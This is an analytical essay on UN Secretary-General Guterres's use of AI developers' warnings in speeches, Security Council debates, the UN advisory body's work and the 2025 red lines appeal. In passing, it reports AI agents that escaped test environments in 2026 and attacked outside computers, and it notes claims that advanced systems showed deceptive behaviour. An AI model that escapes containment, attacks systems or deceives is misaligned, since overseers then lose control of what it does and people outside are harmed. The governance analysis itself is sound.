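| Development is "racing ahead of our understanding of the risks" (16 September) | Amodei, 12 September: self-improving AI could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" |
| "Some call for a pause" (16 September) | Anthropic, June: the world should have the option to "slow or temporarily pause" |
| "Many call for guardrails" (16 September) | Heck's proposed testing law; Altman's "federal framework" |
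| Isolated voluntary pauses will not solve the problem (16 September) | Anthropic, before 14 September: a pause by one company would achieve little |
| "Responsible pacing" (22 September) | Amodei and Altman, 12 September: "pace the frontier" |
| Cold War rivals managed to cooperate (22 September) | Amodei, 12 September: treaties that capped missiles |

The word "pacing" is the best evidence that Guterres or his speechwriters had followed the companies' debate. In Xinhua's report of 16 September he talked about slowing AI development, and six days later he asked for its "responsible pacing". Amodei had used the word in his title and Altman had repeated it, so it was in the news when Guterres's staff were preparing the address. But it is an ordinary word, and he could have chosen it without reading either of them.

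The word "pause" does not describe the September warnings well. Amodei had just ruled out a halt, and the Associated Press does not report Coxon asking for one. Sanders did want a pause, but he is a politician, not an AI developer. Anthropic's June statement is a closer match, though the company asked only for the option to pause. Guterres may have been thinking of other developers or of the 2023 letter.

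Anthropic had already made Guterres's objection to isolated pauses. Downes quotes a report in which the company said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that was missing. Guterres could have taken the point from Anthropic, but anyone who thinks about competition for long is likely to reach it on their own.

Guterres said that many developers wanted guardrails, but the word is too common to identify his source. At least one large company, Anthropic, had been asking for regulation since before September. In an earlier essay that year, Amodei had called for binding rules modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration and argued that frontier models, like aircraft, should have to pass technical tests.

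Guterres and Amodei both used the expression "race to the bottom" about AI safety, but each emphasised the cause closest to his own work. Guterres warned against such a race amid geopolitical divides, Xinhua reports, while Amodei blamed commercial incentives. They also took different lessons from the Cold War. Guterres pointed to the channels that rivals used to prevent misunderstandings, and Amodei pointed to limits on their weapons. Channels for sharing information are easier to set up than limits, but they do not slow development.

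Guterres had already used the basic idea in Geneva in July and as early as 2023, so it cannot have come from the events of September. Coxon and Amodei more likely gave him a reason to bring it up again when reporters and governments were already talking about it.

Guterres's requests overlapped with Amodei's on testing, pacing and outside oversight, but he did not adopt Amodei's whole plan. Amodei wanted democratic governments to coordinate among themselves and, as far as possible, with authoritarian ones, while his company lobbied to keep advanced chips from China. Guterres, who answers to all 193 member states, could hardly divide them that way. He asked the leading AI countries, including both China and the United States, to share information and cooperate on testing.

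## 2023: the first time Guterres cited the developers' alarm

Guterres first cited the developers' alarm in June 2023, two weeks after the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that listed the dangers of AI alongside those of nuclear war. OpenAI had just proposed an international inspection agency and a possible limit on how fast AI could improve. Guterres supported the idea of an agency that summer, but he did not ask for slower progress until 2026.

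### The warnings of spring 2023

In March, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter had already tried to address two of the defects Guterres found in voluntary pauses in 2026, that they were isolated and could not be verified.

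More than 31,000 people have signed the letter, including Elon Musk, but *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that few of the signatures came from the leading laboratories. The letter was mostly a warning about the developers by other people. However, it quoted OpenAI's statement that it might at some point be important to limit the growth of computing power used for new models, and said that this point had come.

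On 22 May Sam Altman and two of his OpenAI co-founders published a proposal, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which called it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They expected that the most powerful projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, test them against safety standards, restrict their use and require audits. It might find such projects by tracking computing power and electricity, since training a large model takes a great deal of both.

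The same proposal raised the idea of pacing three years before Amodei's essay, suggesting that developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier AI capability to a certain rate per year.

OpenAI wanted no licences or audits for models below a high threshold, and it considered the risks of existing systems similar to those of other internet technologies. It asked for limits on products it did not yet sell, which would have been a smaller sacrifice than limits on ChatGPT. It also argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether, because that would take something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail.

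The warning that reached Guterres most clearly was the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it when it came out, among them Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not signed.

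The alarm came from AI developers themselves. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the organisers verified signatories through email confirmation or personal contact.

The sentence contains no recommendation for action. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that this was deliberate, because a long list of interventions would have diluted the message. The brevity allowed people who disagreed about remedies to sign, so a signature did not indicate whether the signatory wanted a pause, an agency or more research. Anyone who cited the statement as a reason for government action had to specify which action they meant.

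### The press conference of 12 June

Guterres had called reporters together to talk about lies and hatred on digital platforms, but he began with AI. He said the alarm bells over it were "deafening" and "loudest from the developers who designed it". "These scientists and experts", he said, had called on the world to act and had described AI as a danger to humanity's existence "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". He concluded that "we must take those warnings seriously".

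Guterres almost certainly meant the extinction statement, though he did not name it. Edith Lederer of the Associated Press asked him about a letter signed by 350 top scientists, "including its makers", and he answered without correcting her.

Guterres's paraphrase was stronger than the original. The signatories had asked for AI to be a priority alongside nuclear war, which someone could support even if they thought the chance of disaster was small, because the loss would be enormous. Calling the two threats "on a par" suggests they are about equally grave. Guterres also left out pandemics and gave the developers most of the credit, although Bengio and many other signatories worked at universities.

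He then cautioned that AI "must not distract us from the damage digital technology is already doing". He had opened with the developers' alarm, but most of his remarks were about that damage. Later in the press conference, he repeated that he took the testimonies seriously but that future catastrophes should not draw attention away from people already being killed.

Guterres told reporters that OpenAI's chief executive had recently attended a meeting of the UN's senior managers. He found it interesting that those "in the front line of the development of AI", a phrase he repeated almost word for word in 2026, were the first to call for regulation. But he added that "it's not clear what exactly some of them mean". He thought it would be a disaster if companies either refused all regulation or left safety to the regulators and otherwise did as they pleased.

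When a reporter asked Guterres whether he supported a pause, he called it "an interesting idea" that would not solve the problem, because he knew of cases where "there is a pause and then everything goes on the same". This objection differs from the one he made in 2026 because it would apply even if every laboratory in the world stopped for six months and inspectors confirmed it. The open letter addressed it by proposing that laboratories write new safety rules during the pause, though six months might not have been enough time.

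He was warmer about an agency, saying he would be "favourable to the idea" of one inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create it. He liked that the IAEA was "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" with some regulatory functions, "even if limited". OpenAI had stressed inspections and the power to restrict dangerous systems, and wanted its agency to let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. Guterres had come to talk about hate speech and disinformation, so he was unlikely to want an agency that ignored them.

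Guterres could plausibly have got the idea from OpenAI. The company's proposal was three weeks old, its chief executive had visited Guterres's managers, and Pamela Falk of CBS News mentioned the proposal in a question. But Guterres did not credit OpenAI, saying only that people had discussed such an agency "on different platforms".

Guterres was not alone in citing the industry. VOA's *UN Chief Considering Watchdog Agency for AI* reports that on the same day Jen Easterly, who ran the US government's cybersecurity agency, said there would have to be some sort of regulation and pointed out that even the industry was saying so. She also thought that if the US could talk to its adversaries about nuclear weapons, it should probably talk to them about AI. The argument was already circulating among officials, so it is hard to credit any later use of it to Guterres.

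### The Security Council meeting of 18 July

Five weeks later the Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI. James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, chaired it. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described the meeting as one of the signature events of Britain's month as president. The British invitation, the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023), named both opportunities and risks in the meeting's title.

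The UN Security Council's official record, *9381st meeting* (2023), shows that Guterres had already made all three steps of his 2026 argument. He first said of AI that "even its own designers have no idea where their stunning technological breakthrough may lead". He then said that its "creators themselves have warned that much bigger, potentially catastrophic and existential risks" lay ahead, and that without action "we are derelict in our responsibilities to present and future generations".

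But he did not ask anyone to slow down. He told the Council, "Never again will technological innovation move as slowly as today", as if the pace could not be changed. He wanted "a race to develop AI for good".

He also welcomed calls for a new UN body and named three models for it: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The IAEA inspects, the aviation body sets standards and the climate panel assesses research, so a government could support the new body without accepting inspectors. Guterres gave a reason to doubt the IAEA model when he said that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "while leaving very little trace".

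#### What the two experts told the Council

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke for the developers. He mainly argued that "we cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private-sector actors", which included his own company. He warned that AI could be misused, since a system that helps people understand biology may also help them make biological weapons. He also warned that AI was unpredictable. Developers did not understand their own systems, he said, and it was "as though we are building engines without understanding the science of combustion". A model could also have subtle faults that nobody noticed until it was in use.

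He asked the diplomats to think of AI as a kind of labour that companies can sell at the speed of a computer, and that keeps getting cheaper and more capable. He said that whoever sells a substitute for human workers gains political influence. In 2026, Guterres made a similar complaint about the transfer of power to companies.

Clark proposed testing as the remedy. There were no standards for checking the most advanced systems for discrimination, misuse or safety, so companies knew more than the governments that were supposed to regulate them. He warned that if governments did not learn to evaluate models, they risked "regulatory capture", in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. He also predicted that an approach would fail if it began with "grand policy ideas" without good measurements to support them. That is an argument for developing testing before founding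 an agency. Anthropic could accept this remedy because it let the company continue building AI systems.

Clark did not mention extinction or ask for a pause. The most alarming testimony that day came from an academic rather than a developer. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had signed the May statement, said that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction, because people had found no way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses. He said nobody had yet given a future superintelligence "practical reasons why it should protect humankind", and that finding a solution might take decades. Yet he considered the AI of 2023 "not truly intelligent". He suggested that the Council set up a working group on AI.

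#### How the governments answered

The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, stressed cooperation with companies and voluntary measures. He said that President Biden had met the leading AI companies in May to remind them of their responsibility to make their systems safe, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. He asked other states to endorse an American declaration on military AI and welcomed "continued discussions" in the Council. He did not mention the new UN body that Guterres had just welcomed.

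China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported a central coordinating role for the UN and said that many of Guterres's proposals "deserve our study". He went further than the Americans on control, saying that humanity needed "the ability to press the pause button at critical moments" and that technology must not run away "like a wild horse". But he wanted each country to be free to govern AI according to its own conditions, and he accused "certain developed countries" of forming "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing the technological progress of others. He could easily have made the same complaint about a limit on frontier development proposed by American companies.

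Russia rejected the premise of the meeting. Dmitry Polyanskiy said it was "not obvious" to his government that AI belonged in the Security Council, and that experts would probably need years to work out what the risks were. Russia was "opposed to establishing supranational oversight bodies for AI", which ruled out anything like the inspectorate OpenAI had in mind. Polyanskiy had also asked a chatbot whether AI threatened international peace and security. The answer said that AI "can pose certain threats" and listed cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation, but he told the Council that it supported his view that the connection between AI and international security was artificial.

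None of the three countries mentioned the developers' warnings. The United States and China described the companies as having duties, and Russia described some of them as instruments of American intelligence.

Other members came closer to assessing how credible the warnings were. Mozambique was willing to negotiate a treaty "in the event that credible evidence emerges indicating that AI poses an existential risk", which implied that a statement signed by the heads of three AI companies was not yet such evidence. Albania's ambassador called people who warned of a danger to civilisation "more alarmist", but he accepted that the engineers who design AI models often do not fully understand how the models arrive at their results. It seems reasonable to accept, as he did, what developers say about the limits of their understanding while treating their forecasts with caution.

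Brazil and Ghana thought the UN's whole membership needed to take up the subject, and Brazil said the General Assembly was the best place to do so. The Council adopted nothing at the 18 July meeting, which lasted a little more than two hours.

### From the Council's agenda to Bletchley

The meeting put AI on the Council's agenda, the lowest of the four effects a speech can have. Guterres's June remarks did not create Britain's interest in the subject. VOA reported that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced a global summit on AI safety the week before. Guterres told reporters on 12 June that the UN would support the summit and not compete with it. The extinction statement came about a week before Sunak's announcement, early enough to have influenced Britain, but Cleverly did not cite it in the Council. He said the summit would consider the risks of AI and how coordinated action could reduce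 them.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, either through misuse or because people failed to control them. The American and Chinese signatures were notable because the two countries' representatives had said little about this danger in July. The declaration is not binding. It assigns developers a special responsibility for safety but does not cite their warnings as a reason for acting, so its only documented links to the extinction statement are timing and subject.

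Britain also announced an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. This changed what a government did and was close to what Clark had asked the Council for. The institute grew out of a task force that Britain had announced in April 2023, before both the extinction statement and Guterres's remarks.

Most UN members were absent from Bletchley, which was not a UN meeting. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, later compared seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none.

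### The Advisory Body and the agency that it did not recommend

Guterres responded with the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which began work on 26 October 2023. He chose its members from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. At the launch, he began with the past year's advances in chatbots and voice cloning, and recalled watching himself give a speech in flawless Chinese, a language he does not speak (*Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*).

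Guterres's idea for the Body predated the developers' alarm. The Body's final report traces it to his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, and The New Arab's *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear* treats the plan as already announced when he spoke on 12 June. The warnings may have made it more urgent, and he mentioned the Body when Lederer asked what the UN would do about the letter. The agency also appeared in the Body's instructions, which said that its second report could recommend the "functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency".

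Several people who had signed the extinction statement joined the Body. James Manyika of Google co-chaired it, and Yi Zeng and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, were members. They served in a personal capacity, and the Body did not expect any member to endorse every point in its conclusions.

The final report came out on 19 September 2024, as the United Nations (2024) announced that day. It made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, a fund for countries that lack computing power and a small AI office under the Secretary-General. On the agency, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote that "we are not recommending this action currently". It gave several reasons:

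- Its consultations had shown that the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far".
- Member states had little appetite for "an expensive new organization", and the Body wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within a year.
- The comparison with nuclear energy has limits. Nuclear technology depends on particular materials, much of which governments control, and nuclear weapons are costly to build and difficult to hide. The Body expected AI weapons to be neither.

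The last reason is a weaker objection to OpenAI's version of the agency than to a general one. A finished model is easy to copy and hide, but training a frontier model takes large amounts of computing power, which OpenAI proposed to track. The Body itself reported that none of the 100 largest computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country, so inspectors would have had few sites to visit, at least at first.

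In the report's summary, the Body wrote that discussions of AI often go to extremes, and that it had met people who expected boundless benefits and others who feared unemployment "and even extinction", with a footnote citing the extinction statement. It treated the statement as an example of one extreme, added that it did not know which future was more likely, and concentrated on near-term risks. Another passage comes closer to Guterres's reasoning. Recalling when physicists first split the atom, the Body wrote that "then, as now, it was telling" that leading scientists were among those who most wanted limits. That passage credits scientists and does not mention companies.

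A survey that the Body commissioned in May 2024 supports this. Of 348 AI experts from 68 countries, 78 per cent were concerned or very concerned about damage to the reliability of information over the next 18 months. Fewer than half were as concerned about AI systems acting autonomously in unintended ways, a category that included loss of control. The invitations went mainly to people in the UN's networks, and the question covered only that period, so the survey does not contradict developers who were worried about the end of the decade. But it helps explain why the Body, which had to find broad agreement, did not build its report around their fears.

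The Body suggested three developments that might later justify an agency: the prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI; systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state; and signs of superintelligence, which it did not see in the systems of 2024. It conceded that AI moves so fast that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to appear, so it wanted the scientific panel to keep watch. It left the decision about an agency to member states and did not define when a system counts as uncontrollable. The models that escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 could therefore be called uncontainable because they got out, or controllable because their developers could still stop the tests.

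### What the General Assembly adopted in 2024

The Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024, before the Body had finished its work. The United States led the first, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China led the second, on helping countries build their AI capacity. Both countries were willing to sponsor a UN resolution on AI when its main subject was development.

States adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September, three days after the Body's final report. They agreed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, similar to the Body's first two recommendations, but no agency. Governments had negotiated the text for months, so the final report came too late to change it, though they had had the Body's interim report since December 2023. Guterres had proposed the Compact in 2021, before the developers raised their alarm. Its passages on AI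 refer to risks in general and do not cite the companies' warnings. States left the terms of the panel and the dialogue for later negotiations, which took until August 2025.

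## Security Council debates of December 2024 and September 2025

Guterres briefed the Security Council on AI again on 19 December 2024, three months after states adopted the Global Digital Compact. This time he did not mention the developers' alarm, and the only developer who spoke saw no cause for alarm yet. In September 2025 senior employees of the leading AI companies signed an appeal for international limits on AI. Two days later the American government told the Council that it rejected international control of AI.

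### December 2024: a developer who was not alarmed

Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, chaired the December meeting a month before the Biden administration left office. Security Council Report wrote that the United States, in its invitation, asked how countries could limit the risks of AI without creating a patchwork of rules that might hamper innovation and deny developing countries its benefits. Two scientists briefed the Council.

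Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, spoke first. He had not signed the 2023 extinction statement. According to the UN Security Council's official record, *9821st meeting* (2024), he said there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk", or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He reasoned that the systems of 2024 dealt mainly with text, had no persistent memory and could not "really reason or plan".

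LeCun had no doubt that AI would one day surpass human intelligence, probably over the next decade or two. He thought superintelligent systems would "do our bidding and remain under our control", with guardrails shaping their behaviour much as unbreakable laws would shape ours. He did not explain how engineers would build these guardrails. This was the part of his forecast that most needed an explanation, because Jack Clark of Anthropic had told the Council in 2023 that developers did not understand the systems they already had.

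LeCun spent more of his time on open models. He said that foundation models, the large general systems that other companies build products on, must be free and open-source, and that data centres around the world should train them together. Otherwise, he said, a handful of companies would control what people everywhere read and watch, which many governments would find unacceptable. People had downloaded Meta's own Llama models 650 million times since mid-2023. He accepted that foundation models need rigorous testing, but on regulation he mainly asked governments to harmonise their rules so they would not hinder open models.

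These conclusions suited his employer, Meta, because a law that let governments block dangerous models would have been especially awkward for an open-source developer. Anyone who suspects that companies warning about AI are exaggerating for commercial reasons should be equally suspicious when a company offers reassurance.

The other scientist, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, sat on an advisory board to Guterres. She was more cautious than LeCun but did not speak of extinction or loss of control. In her own text of the briefing, Li (2024), *Artificial Intelligence and the Maintenance of International Peace and Security*, the risks she named were biased algorithms, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems, and she added that "much remains to be understood about their scale and impact". She welcomed the growing support for global safety standards and wanted any policy to be based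 on solid research.

Li shared LeCun's worry about concentration, but she asked governments to fund computing power, data and basic research of their own rather than asking companies to publish their models. She also proposed a multilateral research institute, a network of laboratories in several countries that would develop AI and set norms for its use. Its experts would not work for the companies, so governments would have less need to rely on what developers told them, whether alarming or reassuring.

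### How Guterres argued that day

In July 2023 Guterres told the Council that AI's creators were warning of catastrophic and existential risks. In December 2024 he cited no developers. He said, as his own judgement, that the growth of AI was "outpacing our ability to govern it", and he reminded members that he had long warned about the technology.

Most of Guterres's examples came from war and politics. Algorithms had reportedly helped to choose targets in recent conflicts, cyberattacks could cripple a country's infrastructure, and deepfakes could set off a diplomatic crisis. He found the combination of AI and nuclear weapons especially alarming. He also counted data centres' use of energy and water as a security risk, because countries might compete for these resources.

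Guterres probably left out an appeal to AI developers' warnings because his requests didn't need it. He asked states to set up the scientific panel and the global dialogue they had promised in September, and to agree on new prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons by 2026. None of these requests depends on a belief that frontier AI could escape human control, and he did not ask anyone to slow down. The appeal would have sounded odd a few minutes before LeCun spoke, but there is no evidence that Guterres left it out for that reason.

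### What LeCun's testimony does to the argument

Guterres's argument depends on the claim that people who build AI are in a position to know whether it is dangerous. A speaker who treats Sam Altman as an authority because he builds AI cannot dismiss LeCun, who had spent decades on the underlying research. "The developers are sounding the alarm" is therefore true only of some developers, and the speaker has chosen which ones to quote.

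A weaker version of the argument still holds. If leading developers disagree about whether a technology could become uncontrollable, governments have good reason to pay for independent testing and a scientific panel to find out who is right, but much weaker reason to slow the whole industry down.

LeCun and the alarmed developers both expected machines to become more intelligent than people, but they differed over how soon this would happen and whether people would stay in control. LeCun was also talking about the AI of 2024, while the 2023 signatories worried mostly about later systems.

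LeCun's description of existing systems soon went out of date. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked outside computers, which is hard to do without planning. He may still be right that people will keep control of superintelligent systems, but a government that had based its policy on his account of what AI could not do would have had to revise that policy within two years.

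### How the Council responded in December 2024

No member argued with LeCun by name. South Korea's ambassador came closest to the developers' warnings when he said that future threats could come from "AI being out of human control" as well as from people who abuse it, but he cited a book by Henry Kissinger as his authority. Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit a year earlier, devoted most of its speech to opportunities. Mozambique had said in 2023 that it would negotiate a treaty if credible evidence of existential risk emerged. It now asked for binding rules on AI in armed conflict and did not return to existential risk.

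Ecuador thought countries might eventually need an international regulator for the physical products that AI depends on, presumably computer chips. This resembled OpenAI's 2023 proposal to track computing power. Russia repeated that the Council was the wrong place to discuss AI and complained that the United States wanted to govern everyone's technology except its own.

Blinken wanted the Council's members to "help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI", which was more ambitious than might have been expected from the country with the most to lose. He also listed what his government had already done, mostly through voluntary agreements. American companies had promised to make their systems safer, and in November 2024 the United States had launched an international network of AI safety institutes to develop shared tests.

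The meeting lasted a little over two hours and produced no text. Its only effect was to put the subject on the Council's agenda. Guterres had not yet made his argument from AI developers' own warnings, so other speakers could not have repeated it. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI later that month, but the Netherlands and South Korea had drafted it well before the meeting, and an Assembly committee had already approved it by 165 votes to 2.

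### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025 the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN's 80th anniversary meeting. The French Center for AI Safety (2025), one of the organisers, planned a further presentation at UN headquarters three days later. The appeal gave governments until the end of 2026 to agree on red lines for AI that would apply across borders and be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by that date. The organisers define a red line as a prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to allow under any circumstances.

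The text contains a version of Guterres's argument. It says that many experts, "including those at the forefront of development", warn that people will find it increasingly hard to keep meaningful control of AI, and it concludes that governments must act decisively. This time some of those developers had put their names to a remedy as well as a warning. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* counted more than 200 signatories at the launch, and there have since been over 300. Those from the industry include:

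- Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist;
- Jason Clinton, the chief information security officer of Anthropic;
- Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind;
- Peter Norvig, a director of engineering at Google.

They signed as individuals, so their signatures did not commit their employers. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had all signed the extinction statement, do not appear on the organisers' list of prominent signatories. They may not have been asked, but it is also easier for a chief executive to sign a sentence about priorities than a demand for enforceable prohibitions with a deadline.

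The companies that signed as organisations include Conjecture, a small British AI firm, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer of large models, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Z.ai's signature matters more than its size suggests, because it shows that American developers are not the only ones who want international limits.

#### What the call left open

The organisers offer examples of red lines but do not ask signatories to endorse any particular one. Some would forbid certain uses of AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons. Others would forbid certain kinds of system, such as those that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and those that nobody could shut down immediately after losing control of them.

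Gizmodo complained that the call left the details to governments, which was "kinda the hard part". The criticism is fair, although a long list of prohibitions would probably have reduced the number of signatures, as Dan Hendrycks had feared with the extinction statement. The effect of the rule on self-improvement, for example, depends on who gives the authorisation. If a company's managers can give it, the rule would hardly restrict a company that chooses to use its models to build better ones, but if a regulator must give it, the rule could slow the whole industry.

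The organisers' timetable would have missed the deadline in their own text even if every step had succeeded. They suggested several steps for 2026, including a first set of red lines at a summit in India in February and a consultation at the Global Dialogue in July. By the end of the year, the General Assembly could pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could open talks on a binding treaty. Either would have been a considerable achievement, but a treaty that states have only begun to negotiate is not operational and has no enforcement.

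The organisers proposed enforcement through national regulators, which would license and audit advanced systems, and an international body modelled on the IAEA, which would verify compliance. Guterres's advisory body had declined to recommend a similar agency a year earlier. The organisers answered the complaint that governments would never agree by pointing out that the great powers negotiated treaties on nuclear and biological weapons during the Cold War, and that other countries banned landmines without them.

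The landmine comparison is the weaker of the two. A country that gives up landmines removes a danger from its own land whatever the great powers do, but a ban on dangerous frontier models that left out the United States and China would not cover most of the companies able to build them.

### The Council debate of 24 September 2025

Two days after the launch, President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea opened a three-hour debate on AI in the Security Council. Both invited experts were academics. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, said that AI could surpass most people at most mental tasks in five to ten years if current trends continued, according to the United Nations' transcript of the debate, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Yet scientists "do not know how to design AIs that will not harm people", he said. He named three dangers: a concentration of power, deliberate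 misuse, and loss of control. He argued that governments should plan for loss of control even if its probability is small, because it could be permanent.

Bengio told the Council about the red lines appeal, which he had signed. He added that countries that distrust each other need a way to check that the others are keeping an agreement, a condition the appeal mentions only briefly. Researchers, he said, were still working on the software and hardware to do this. He also said OpenAI had concluded that AI systems built on known designs would always produce some false statements. This was a research result rather than a warning, and it is better evidence than an executive's fears because other scientists can check it.

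Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, said that today's leading models "underperform for many non-English languages", according to Mishra's *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council*. She wanted governments to fund smaller systems that learn from less data, so that more countries could build their own. This conflicts with any plan that depends on watching a few large developers, because inspectors would have many more places to visit if smaller systems became as capable as the largest ones.

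#### Guterres's four priorities

Guterres again made his case without the developers. He set out four priorities:

1. Humans must keep control over the use of force, including any decision to use nuclear weapons.
2. Countries need coherent rules for AI, with legal reviews and human accountability for military systems.
3. Governments, technology platforms and the media must protect people in conflicts from AI-generated deception.
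4. Richer countries should help poorer ones gain the skills, data and computing power to use AI.

The list does not include loss of control over frontier AI. Guterres also did not mention the red lines appeal, although it had the same 2026 deadline as the treaty he wanted on autonomous weapons. He said the world had agreed on rules for nuclear arms and aviation safety, and could do so again before the "window of opportunity" closed. When he spoke, a year before he told the Assembly that developers were sounding the alarm, OpenAI's chief scientist had already signed a public appeal.

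#### The American rejection

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Council that the United States "totally" rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" and global governance of AI. Nine months earlier, under President Biden, the United States had wanted the Council to help enforce norms. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, noted the change of tone.

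Kratsios also rejected the alarm itself. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, he included "so-called 'existential risks'" among the "ideological fixations" that endanger progress. In the same speech he praised American companies for making AI more reliable. Senior people at those companies had just signed a text saying some advanced systems had already shown "deceptive and harmful behavior". A government can trust a company's engineers about how well their products work and distrust them about the dangers, but it ought to explain why, and Kratsios did not address their warning.

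He did have an argument against regulation that does not depend on whether the risk is real. He said too many rules encourage centralisation and make it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. LeCun had also worried about a few companies controlling AI, and Bengio about a few companies or countries. They disagreed about whether international rules would prevent or cause that concentration.

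It is unclear how much the United States had ruled out. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* described Kratsios as refusing any international oversight, and CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* described scepticism even towards voluntary agreements. But Kratsios also spoke of "cooperation of statesmen", and the incident notifications that Washington proposed to China a year later would involve no central authority. The American position could therefore accommodate a red line agreed between two governments, but not a UN inspectorate.

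#### How other governments responded

CSIS, a research institute in Washington, found that only the United States pushed back, while most other countries wanted to cooperate on AI through the UN. China called the Security Council's role "indispensable". Panama's foreign minister said that private companies could not go on developing AI without public scrutiny, and he did not rely on the companies' own warnings to make that argument.

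In 2023 Russia had dismissed the connection between AI and international security as artificial. Now its representative conceded that nobody fully understood the risks, and that a race to develop AI without matching work on safety could threaten humanity's future. He still thought the Council was the wrong place to deal with AI, partly because he believed Western countries had too many of its seats.

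In the debate, Lee compared AI to "a very cute tiger cub" that might grow up to devour its owners, an image he took from Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked on AI at Google until 2023. If AI did bring about humanity's downfall, as many experts warned, Lee thought the cause would probably be a failure to agree on common rules. He used experts' fears as a reason for governments to cooperate, much as Guterres had in 2023. However, he said that trying to reverse technological progress was unrealistic, and he expected countries to keep competing. The UN's summary of the debate mentions no resolution or joint statement.

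### What became of the red lines by late 2026

In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement. At the India summit in February, the first opportunity to reach it, Kratsios repeated that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP, *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The organisers of the red lines appeal say they held a workshop in Delhi during the summit, but they do not claim that leaders there endorsed any red lines.

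The organisers' account of the campaign's first months is mostly about meetings, including six workshops in five countries and talks with diplomats from more than twenty. The same six dangers came up at every workshop, among them loss of control, cyberattacks and help with making weapons of mass destruction. The organisers saw this as a sign that countries might agree on what is unacceptable. It is weak evidence, since people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to favour them already, and diplomats can discuss a prohibition without having the authority to accept it.

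They also point to Anthropic, which held to its limits at some cost in early 2026 when it refused to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US military. Anthropic acted on its stated limits, but it was defending its own rules against its own government, and nothing suggests that the appeal influenced it. Such limits are weak because whoever sets them can remove them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge on uncontrollable models.

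The closest response from governments came on 22 September 2026, exactly a year after the red lines campaign launched. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The campaign wanted any treaty to include a list of prohibitions, a means of verification and an independent body. The leaders supported something like verification and an independent body, at least in principle, but not the prohibitions, which were the main purpose of the appeal.

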